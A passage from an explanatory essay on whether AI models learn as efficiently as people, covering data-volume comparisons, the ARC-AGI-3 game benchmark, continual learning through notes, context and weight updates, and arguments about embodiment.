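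The result depends heavily on the data rate assumed for each optic nerve fibre. In slides from 2024, LeCun assumed ten bytes a second and a smaller body of text, and calculated that the child had received 57 times as much data as the text contained. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* revises this estimate using measurements from guinea-pig retinas, which suggest about ten *bits* a second, and accounts for both eyes seeing nearly the same scene. This gives 300 terabytes of visual data by age 12, compared with 80 terabytes for the largest open text collections. Text can also be compressed to roughly 4 bits per token, and by that measure the child's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much data as the text contains.

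But vision is compressible too, probably far more so. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the raw bitrate of the senses meaningless because most of what arrives is predictable. At LeCun's rate, someone who stares at a computer screen for an hour receives 7 gigabytes, nearly all of it repetition. Image models can represent a picture with a few hundred tokens. Even if every waking second until the age of 18 brought a completely new picture worth 256 tokens, the total would be about 10¹¹ tokens, and the model would again have received more data.

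| What is counted | Person | Model | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, to age 13 | 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | Model, 150,000 times |
| Picture tokens, to age 18, against text tokens | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹³ | Model, 200 times |
| Bytes of vision, to age 4, against bytes of text | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹³ | Child, 2 times |
| Bits of vision, to age 12, against compressed text | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | Child, 15 times |

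The relevant row of the table depends on which data builds the skill. Vision obviously matters for seeing and moving, but it seems to matter much less for reasoning and language. Byrnes estimates that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are as capable as sighted people except at tasks that require sight. A blind adult has heard about as many words as a sighted one, and the model has still read a hundred thousand times more. Byrnes also points out that today's leading models train on images, which the table leaves out.

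Dwarkesh also cites deaf people, who he thinks take in far fewer than 200 million words. Evidence from blindness supports the point better, because he offers no measurement for deaf people, and deaf children who grow up among fluent signers get plenty of language.

### More data or better learning

Dwarkesh uses the word gap to argue more broadly that AI has progressed mainly because companies supplied more and better data, and that models haven't become much better at learning from it. He counts reinforcement learning as another way of supplying data, because the company is in effect using computation to produce good examples. It has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, keeps the attempts that an automatic checker accepts, and trains the model to produce more like them.

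The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the start, so companies also buy demonstrations from people who have the skill. Dwarkesh found job advertisements for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A human trainee, by comparison, might do a textbook problem once or twice.

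He also cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He argues that rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy its training tricks that way, so data must be what matters. This is suggestive at best, because researchers also publish methods, change employers and work things out independently, and any of these would help rivals catch up.

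O'Neill replied in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* that the gap measures "the wrong loop". O'Neill considers pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, grotesquely wasteful, but it produces a model that can learn a new task from its input without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, or copy a new notation from a single example. A newly hired programmer does much the same, and nobody counts her years of schooling as part of the data she needed to learn the task.

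Like-for-like experiments give O'Neill some support. Gwern lists several in which networks learn about as well as people or animals from the same small amount of data. In one, researchers raised newborn chicks in virtual reality and trained a transformer on what the chicks had seen. The transformer learned to recognise the same objects from new angles.

Dwarkesh's best counter-argument is that a pretrained model still seems to need large amounts of expert data for each new speciality, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This is consistent with O'Neill's point if models learn quickly only when a new task resembles things they have already learned. Finding out how far the quick learning extends requires testing models on tasks that are as unfamiliar as possible.

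### Evolution as pretraining

The human genome is too small to specify each synapse, and also too small to hold a trained model's weights. This counts against the idea that children only seem to learn quickly because evolution did their pretraining over hundreds of millions of years. The genome's 3 billion base pairs, at 2 bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. Dwarkesh guesses that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion weights. At two bytes each, those weights take up 10 terabytes, over 13,000 times as much as the whole genome.

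The genome could still carry a good way of learning, because a learning method can take little information. The code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the weights it produces. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist whom Dwarkesh interviewed, thinks evolution's main contribution was a set of built-in rewards, such as hunger, social approval and curiosity, that steer a child towards useful experience. Rewarding curiosity has helped machines too. Agent57, a DeepMind program that received a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set, including some on which earlier programs had scored almost nothing. Byrnes doubts that rewards explain most of the gap and suspects that the brain uses a learning method nobody has found yet.

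Engineers can also make a network learn faster by first training it on artificial data. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained a language model on about 160 million tokens of moving grid patterns, each generated by a random rule that the model had to infer from the pattern so far. When they then trained it on ordinary text, it learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without this preparation. Preparing the model with these patterns helped more than preparing it with ten times as much web text. So a network can learn general habits of inference from relatively little data, though a factor of 1.6 is tiny compared with 150,000.

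### Less computation or less data

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed capability falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, but the data needed doesn't necessarily fall with it. Training a conventional language model takes about six FLOP per weight for every token, so using fewer weights saves computation even if the number of tokens stays the same. For example, Mixtral 8×7B uses only about a quarter of its weights for each token, which saves nearly three-quarters of the arithmetic but doesn't reduce the amount of training data.

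Models can also learn from less data without using less computation. Four passes over the same text can teach a model almost as much as one pass over four times as much new text, with the same amount of computation. In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those already in a collection, then used the new documents for further training. This achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that twenty times as much real text would have brought, though writing the documents took extra computation. Companies have had little reason to use such methods while new text was cheap.

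Making models larger also lets them learn more from each token, but only up to a point. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to a model's loss *L*, which measures how badly it predicts text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. We can use this formula to calculate how much data an infinitely large model would save.

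1. Computation is proportional to *N* × *D*. For a fixed amount of it, the loss is lowest when α*A*/*N*ᵅ equals β*B*/*D*ᵝ.
2. At that point, the size term *A*/*N*ᵅ is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term *B*/*D*ᵝ.
3. In an infinitely large model the size term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss.
4. Since the data term varies as 1/*D*^0.28, the number of tokens can fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

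A later correction of the constants puts the limit at about 7. Dwarkesh rounds the limit to 10 and concludes that humans must be "on a different scaling curve altogether", since no increase in size would make a model of this kind need 100,000 times less data.

The limit applies only to a model whose size and data are in balance, and many useful models are deliberately made too small for their data because small models take less compute to run. If the size term were four times the data term, unlimited size would cut the data needed by a factor of about 300. Self-driving cars may need some of their enormous training mileage to make up for their small computers. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion 4-bit weights, while a brain has around 150 trillion synapses.

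A reader of Dwarkesh's essay also objected that loss doesn't measure the skill people care about. Humans are worse than language models at predicting the next word, so they never reach the standard on that measure, however much they read. Another reader pointed out that a small drop in loss might help a model learn new tasks much faster.

BabyLM instead limits the amount of training text, to 100 million words in its main track, and the organisers test the models on grammar and comprehension. On those tests, the winning design in 2023 beat models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants that year tried presenting the text in order from easy to hard, but it mostly didn't help. The best model in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. Entries that used more computation tended to score higher, and for 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes over the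 text.

A machine can learn a good deal of English grammar from about 10⁸ words, roughly as many as a child encounters by age 13. That isn't enough to train a useful assistant, but a 13-year-old also lacks skills that a useful assistant needs, such as drafting contracts. Much of the extra text in a training set of 10¹³ words probably supplies knowledge that no single person has.

### Unfamiliar games

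ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct attempt so far to measure how efficiently a trained model learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. The test consists of 135 small video games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets no instructions and has to discover both the goal and the rules.

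At each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key, undoing a move or selecting a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols to minimise prior knowledge, so the games require only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

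The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean a typical person can solve all of them. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. It excludes people who got stuck, so it is stricter than an average participant's performance.

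If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The foundation stops a run at five times the human median, where the score would be 4%. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15, so an AI that completes the first three levels at the human rate and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

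ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, and a model can reason for any length of time between them. The test therefore measures how much experience a learner needs, not how much computation it uses.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. If every game had five levels, a score of 0.50% would be equivalent to completing the first level of about four of the 55 games at the human rate and nothing else. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also scored below 1%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

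Part of the problem was memory, because on the foundation's standard harness a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled in July when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the leaderboard.

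In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "provider adapter", a harness that uses the memory features OpenAI designed for its models. Both were records, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapter. At its maximum reasoning setting on the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

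Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers object to the use of a proprietary harness. They have a point when the purpose is to rank companies' models, since the standard harness tests every model under the same conditions. For a comparison with people, this adapter seems fairer, because a human player doesn't forget her own reasoning after each move. The foundation now publishes scores from both harnesses. The adapter manages the model's memory but doesn't supply a strategy for the games. A harness built around known games, by contrast, can be very misleading. In the foundation's early tests, one raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. For the same reason, the perfect score on the 25 public games that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists for a custom harness called Tycho is weak evidence.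 Those games are also easier, and the foundation doesn't normally verify scores on that leaderboard.

It is harder to say what Astra had learned beforehand. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to worry about this. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC puzzle, the model's reasoning used the right colour for each number although the prompt had never mentioned colours, so it had probably seen such puzzles in training. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful but doesn't rule it out. Human volunteers may also have prior experience, from years of playing video games.

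Even so, the result is strong evidence against the idea that machines can learn only from huge numbers of examples. After pretraining, at least one model can work out unfamiliar rules in fewer actions than most human players who succeed. It used a lot of computation, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its volunteers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

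### Where examples are scarce

Dwarkesh concedes that a model can be useful even if its training has low sample efficiency. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before she could program would never be worth training, but a company can train a model once and spread the expense over billions of uses. Common office tasks are done often enough to supply the training examples. One of his readers compared the field's interest in sample efficiency to the career mistake of working on your weaknesses instead of making the most of your strengths.

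The weakness matters more where nobody can produce many examples. Dwarkesh asks in *The next paradigm* how anyone would train an AI to build a business, win court cases or help a candidate win an election. Each attempt happens in the real world, and the result may not be known for months or years. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test learning under these conditions, because its games have fixed rules and a clear end, and a player can finish most of them in minutes. ARC Prize gives similar reasons for not calling Astra AGI. A lawyer may see only a few dozen trials in a decade, and she gets better partly because she still remembers the early ones. A model that learns only in context loses what it learned once the context is gone.

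## Learning on the job

A new employee in an accounts department makes mistakes in her first week that she won't make in her sixth month, because by then she has learned things like which supplier sends every invoice twice. A language model in the same job would have the same weights in the sixth month as on the first day, unless its maker released a new version. It could use an old correction only if the software around it had kept a record of it.

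### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

A network stores what it has learned in weights that many tasks share, so changing a weight for one task can change the outputs on others. Suppose a program scores emails for urgency by adding one weight if the email asks for a refund and another if it comes from a wholesale customer. Both weights are 1, so a wholesale customer's refund request correctly scores 2. Then a supervisor tells the program that a refund request from anyone else should score 0. The training procedure lowers the refund weight from 1 to 0, since no other weight contributed to the wrong answer. This fixes the new case, but a wholesale customer's refund request now scores 1 instead of 2, although the correction was only meant for other customers.

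A refund weight of 0 and a wholesale weight of 2 would give the right answer in both cases. The training procedure finds these values if it keeps alternating between the two examples. It went wrong because it used only the new example.

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As it learned the new sums, it lost the ability to do the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

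Experts disagree about how serious a problem forgetting still is. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says it is no less inevitable in modern language models, and that larger ones may even suffer more from it. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher who compares learning in people and networks, disagrees in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* He points out that companies train models in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. Wider networks forget less, partly because the updates for different tasks interfere less with one another. Knowledge that seems lost often survives in a network's inner layers, so retraining the output layers recovers it.

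Lampinen's evidence is convincing for planned training, because a company chooses the data and tests the model before releasing it. It is less convincing for an assistant that would train itself every night on whatever happened in one office that day.

### Fast and slow memory

People forget too, but usually gradually. On one influential account, the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by dividing learning between the hippocampus and the cortex. The hippocampus stores an experience quickly in a group of neurons that overlaps little with other groups, so a new memory disturbs few old ones. The cortex learns the experience slowly as the hippocampus replays it among others, much as the email program learned both cases by alternating between them.

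Some of the evidence comes from Henry Molaison, who lost much of his hippocampus in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. Afterwards he couldn't form lasting memories of new events, but he still remembered much of his childhood, as one would expect if older memories no longer depended on the hippocampus.

Engineers borrowed the idea for DQN, the Atari program, which stored its recent moves and trained on random samples of them. Lampinen notes that storing exact experiences seemed impractical as tasks grew more numerous and complex. He also thinks the division of labour is less sharp in the brain than in a language model. Synapses change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, whereas a model's context changes with every token and its weights don't change during use.

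### Context and notes

The simplest substitute for learning is to keep everything in the context, where the model can consult the exact words. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on LessWrong, compares a context of 128,000 tokens to a 300-page book, and some models accept one or two million tokens. An employee who comes across 2,000 words an hour would accumulate about 2 million words in six months of full-time work, or roughly 2.7 million tokens, which is too many for even the longest of these contexts. Long contexts also need a lot of memory. If LLaMA-3 70B could handle two million tokens, its key-value cache would take up about 670 gigabytes, more than three times what a TPU v7 holds.

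Notes take up less room. Many harnesses have the model write down what it learned, then load a short file of notes at the start of each session and let the model search longer documents as needed. Notes can last indefinitely, but they contain only what the model selected, and they go out of date. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says that agents still repeat the same errors over long periods of use and have trouble with conflicting or outdated information. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a model that kept rewriting and condensing its notes. The notes helped at first, but eventually the model did worse than it would have with no notes.

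*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measures how much memory helps by running the same systems with and without a record of earlier tasks. One test uses a database of product reviews with obscure column names and prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The system answers 40 questions and scores higher if it uses fewer queries, so it helps to remember which unit each price is in. Halfway through, the names and formats change, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The other tests include forecasting sales, playing poker and working in an unfamiliar codebase.

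The gain is the improvement due to memory, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40% without memory and 55% with it has gained 15 of the 60 points between its first score and the maximum, or 25%. The maximum is the highest possible score on the test, which a person might not reach either.

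| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| History, summarised when long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Its own notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Short notes, retrieved when relevant (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
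| A playbook, revised after each task (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Its own notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems designed to manage memory. It did beat the notepad and the playbook, but Mem0 matched it with the same model, and the margins of error are several points wide. The best system learned most in sales forecasting and in mapping radio signals. It gained very little in poker, the codebase or a test of combining evidence from several medical studies. A common failure was reaching a wrong conclusion early and keeping it despite feedback.

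Newer models may do better. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, performed much better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that retained its reasoning between steps. But those games are short, and even the tests by Asawa and colleagues involve only tens of tasks in a row, far fewer than an employee completes in six months.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same role. In one task, a team builds chips around an old version of a processor design. The system lists the bug fixes in newer versions, uses the list to explain a faulty counter, and adapts the fixes to the old design. It then has to satisfy a security reviewer and write up the remaining faults for customers. The weights stay fixed, but the system can keep notes. If it fails an assignment, it gets some feedback and one chance to revise. If it fails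 again, the task ends and the remaining assignments count as failed.

The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments and completed all five in 28 of the 120 tasks. Much of this low result is due to the strict scoring, so it is weak evidence that the system failed to learn. Of the assignments it reached, the system passed 86% at the first stage, 66% at the second, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth. These rates don't prove that it did learn, because it reached the later stages only in tasks that suited it. The exam's developers say that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a separate comparison in which the system's memory is reset before each task.

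The choice of harness made a large difference. With the same six models, the Hermes-Agent harness averaged 28.17% and the OpenClaw harness averaged 16.75%, though the two may differ in more than how they handle memory.

### Changing the weights

A company can also put new lessons into the weights by training the model further, mixing old data with the new to limit forgetting. This can preserve skills that are hard to describe in notes. But this training usually happens months after the lesson, and the company that makes the model may never see what an employer taught it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has updated its model with user data as often as every five hours. Everyone gets the same update, though, so the model learns what programmers in general want rather than how one firm works.

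Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) customises a model with fewer resources by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the originals alone, which protects earlier skills. Each set takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer, which compares the method to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. LoRA works well for adjusting what a model can already do, but it can't teach the model an entirely different subject.

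Some experimental models change their weights while people use them. Titans, which Google researchers published at the end of 2024, has a small memory network that updates when the input is surprising, while the main network stays fixed. *Nested Learning* (2025), by the same researchers, extends this idea to a network whose parts update at different speeds. The fast parts take in new information and the slow parts preserve what the network has already learned, rather like the hippocampus and the cortex.

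*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which researchers put these blocks into a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. They then had it learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very little written material, one after the other. A model that relied only on its context forgot the first language when it learned the second. With three speeds of memory, the model did nearly as well on the first language as if it had learned only that one.

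This is good evidence that the method reduces forgetting between two lessons, but a job involves thousands. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the researchers were probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". The lead author, Ali Behrouz, said he doubted the work was enough to achieve continual learning.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model writes its own training material about each new passage and uses it to update its weights. When researchers gave it a series of passages, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined but never collapsed completely. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that tests each update for forgetting and rejects or weakens the harmful ones, though it can protect only the abilities it tests.

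Separate weights for each user would also be expensive, because a chip could no longer read each weight once and use it for every user. If a thousand employees each had their own version of LLaMA-3 70B, the weights would take up 140 terabytes instead of 140 gigabytes. Updating only a small part of the network for each user would be less expensive. A model that keeps learning is also harder to trust, because it may no longer behave as it did in its safety tests, as the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in 2026.

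### Byrnes and the prosaic case

Steven Byrnes thinks that longer contexts and better notes are no substitute for continual learning. They help a model keep track of information, but a person also acquires new concepts and builds more concepts on them. He says no set of notes could replace the 20 years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert.

He also does not think a model can acquire this ability by imitating learners. His example is a transformer that learns from a record of DQN improving at an Atari game.

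1. DQN improves over millions of steps because each step changes its weights and later steps build on earlier ones.
2. After training, the transformer's weights stay fixed.
3. To go on improving beyond what it saw in the record, the transformer would have to work out in its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates as it reads, what all those changes to DQN's weights would have done.
4. The only practical way to do that is to run DQN's learning procedure, and anyone who does so is no longer relying on imitation.

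Byrnes also proposes an experiment in which researchers train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. Following a sentence about eigenvectors requires knowing what a matrix is, and the model has only a limited number of layers in which to work out one idea after another before it writes the next token.

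Critics reply that a model can write down an explanation of matrices, read it back and use it to understand the next idea, so the number of layers doesn't limit the whole chain of reasoning. Byrnes answers that the model is no better prepared to understand these notes than it was to understand the textbook. He said at the time that nobody had tried the experiment.

The fourth step of Byrnes's argument is the most doubtful. A useful model doesn't have to reproduce DQN's procedure, and a cruder way of improving might be good enough. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, which can reward good note-taking directly. Byrnes gives reason to doubt that imitation alone leads to open-ended learning, but he doesn't prove it impossible. He expects somebody eventually to write a program that learns continually by updating its weights, so he objects to a method, not to digital hardware.

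The opposing view, sometimes called prosaic continual learning, is that most jobs don't require inventing a new field such as linear algebra. A new accounts clerk already knows bookkeeping but has to learn about the company's suppliers, exceptions and preferences, and a model could write down nearly all of that. Suppose a model has a context of a million tokens and needs half of it for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, its notes will fill the other half in 50 days. By then there may be a new release that can condense the old notes and write better ones. A company can train a model to write useful notes by giving them to a fresh copy and rewarding the original according to how well the copy does.

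Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI holds a similar view. Transformer quotes him as saying that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way humans learn.

The prosaic case is convincing where the lessons are facts and rules, but weaker for skills that people can't put into words, like those of the driver in Dreyfus's example. A new release may be better at such skills in general, but it won't have learned the ones that can only be learned on this job. The calculation also assumes that notes stay accurate as the model condenses them, and the result in *Always-On Agents* is a reason to doubt that.

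### The problems Lampinen thinks remain

Lampinen says that researchers focused too long on forgetting, and that the harder problem is getting each thing a system learns to help with the others. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may improve her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't learn an unfamiliar field as efficiently or reliably as that experience would suggest.

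Asawa and colleagues found a similar weakness. They separately measured performance on the first task after each change of conditions, where a system has to apply old lessons without new feedback. GPT-5.4 with its whole history in context gained almost nothing on these first tasks. Its overall gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* also identifies the lack of a general way for a model to keep what it learns in context once that context is gone. One method, context distillation, trains a model to answer without a document as it would with the document in its context. But a company can't do this for every conversation. Lampinen thinks it may be enough to combine this training with notes and retrieval, especially as smaller models become more capable and cheaper to update. Or it may be necessary to remove the boundary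 between context and weights, so that a system learns over every timescale, as a brain does. He adds that a model may not need continual learning to reach a particular goal, and that models already seem to have produced new insights in mathematics without it.

### How long a new method might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the idea that human-level AI must be far off if it needs a new method. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under one version of the rule, if the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years for the next is *a*/(*a* + *t*).

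The transformer is nine years old. The formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the figures are about five years and sixteen years. He thinks the wait will be shorter because the field now has many more researchers. He also expects a new method to spread faster than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because companies had to build up to larger models, and they now have the computers.

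The same formula gives a 25% chance that an advance like the transformer takes more than 27 years, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. The chance of a solution within the next 12 years is only about 25% if the count starts 37 years ago, when McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting. Large computers don't guarantee quick adoption either. Titans came out at the end of 2024, but in 2026 *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reported that no frontier model learned by updating its weights during use.

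Alexander is right that needing a new method doesn't imply a long delay, but his rule can't show that the delay will be short. Experts' guesses also vary widely. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a satisfying solution in 2026, while Dwarkesh Patel didn't expect one within the next few years.

### A six-week test

An employer can test whether a system learns on the job by giving it the same work as several new recruits. The work should depend on local rules that could not have been in any model's training data, such as how one firm classifies its invoices.

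1. Before starting, test the system on unrelated work that it already does well.
2. For four weeks, give the system and the recruits 20 related tasks a week, with the same documents and tools. After each task, have a supervisor correct their mistakes in the same way.
3. Run another copy of the system on the same tasks, but wipe its memory before each one. Since nobody can wipe a recruit's memory, ask people who are new to the work to do some of the later tasks for comparison.
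4. At the start of the third week, change one rule and count how often each learner goes on applying the old one.
5. Give them none of this work in the fifth week. In the sixth, set a different kind of assignment to which some of the lessons apply, without saying which.
6. Also in the sixth week, repeat some early tasks with new details, along with the unrelated work from step 1, to check for forgetting.

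Suppose the system completes 70% of its tasks in the fourth week, and the copy without memory completes 50%. The system's gain is 20/50, or 40%. If the recruits complete 76% and the newcomers 40%, the recruits' gain is 36/60, or 60%. The system does almost as well as the recruits, but it has learned less and may fall behind when the work changes. Small differences are weak evidence, because even over all 80 tasks a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

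The system matches a person at learning this job if it improves as much as a typical recruit and does as well on the new assignments. It should also repeat corrected mistakes no more often than the recruit, give up the old rule as quickly and lose no more of its earlier ability. The employer should repeat the final week's tests after six months, because notes that work well for 80 tasks may be disorganized after a thousand. A system that fails the comparison can still be worth using if it starts out better than the recruits ever become, as long as the job stays the same.

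## Acting in the physical world

A model that learned bookkeeping as well as any clerk still couldn't mend a burst pipe. People draw two conclusions from failures like this. The first is that general intelligence can develop only in something with a body that senses and acts. The second is that a system without a body can't do much of the useful work people do, however well it thinks. Evidence for either claim may be irrelevant to the other, because a model that can't mend a pipe may still reason well.

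### Whether intelligence needs a body

Rodney Brooks made the best-known engineering case for embodiment at MIT in the 1980s and early 1990s. He pointed out that evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, but less than half a billion to get from insects to people. Writing is only 5,000 years old. He inferred that sensing, moving and staying alive are the hard part, and that reasoning comes fairly easily to an animal that can already do those things. Most AI researchers of the time had started with reasoning, writing programs that worked from a simplified description of the world.

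Brooks's six-legged robot Genghis, from 1989, had no map and no central plan. Small programs linked its sensors to its legs in layers. One layer made it stand, another made it walk, and later ones made it lift its legs over obstacles and follow warm bodies. In the 2012 essays by Brooks, Hassabis and others, Brooks gave the example of social insects, whose behaviour depends partly on the shape of the nest they have built.

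The time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor measure of how hard that ability is to engineer, because engineers can use other materials and methods. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without ever having moved through the physical world. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), grants that language models became fluent without the experience of the world that people had expected them to need. *Language writ large* (2025) suggests that some of the models' coherence comes from constraints in human language. But people with bodies wrote the text the models were trained on, so the models' success doesn't show that intelligence could arise if nothing had ever had a body.

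Yann LeCun argues that children learn mostly by looking, and that machines need to learn from more than text. He wants machines to have a world model, which predicts what will happen if the machine takes a certain action, so that it can compare actions before choosing one. CNIL's *From language models to world models* notes that other researchers use the term differently, and that LeCun's version has to represent possible futures as well as the present. According to Brown University (2026), he wants to train such models on video, audio and other noisy data, and considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. Gamble, whose firm invests in AMI Labs, reports in *AI for the Real World* that LeCun still considers today's models useful.

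Meta published a world model called V-JEPA 2 in 2025, while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist. Researchers trained it on over a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of footage of robot arms. To move a cup, the program turns the camera's view and a picture of the goal into lists of numbers. It predicts the list that each of many possible movements would produce, carries out the movement whose list is closest to the goal's, and repeats the process with the camera's new view. In two laboratories that weren't in its training data, it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, and people had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages.

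This is good evidence that a machine can learn from video something useful for action, but it doesn't show that a machine needs to train on video to reason about law or mathematics.

### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers the more basic objection that language models don't genuinely think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He rejects the premise that thought requires senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything or form a mental image. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man created floating in the air who can't see anything or feel his own limbs but would still affirm that he exists.

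A pure thinker might first judge that one plus one is two and later prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers argues that such a being is possible if we can coherently conceive of it and nothing about the nature of thought rules it out. He finds no convincing reason to think anything does. The concept *red* may depend on the senses, for example, but it is much less plausible that *two* does.

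Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would have limits. It couldn't fully grasp the concepts *red*, *loud* or *walking*, and it couldn't know how to ride a bicycle. Being able to read and write would help a great deal, because it could then learn about Barack Obama from text, much as people learn about someone they have never met. Chalmers also notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without image training got similar scores on standardised exams.

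His argument is about whether thought is possible without a body, not how easy it is to learn to think without one. He thinks a person born without any working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. A body could therefore greatly help a learner even if thought doesn't strictly require one. A model trained on text gets some of that help indirectly, because people with bodies wrote the text.

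### What word ratings reveal

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) treats part of the dispute as measurable. If a system trained only on text represents concepts the same way as one with senses, there is little reason to say the senses matter for those concepts.

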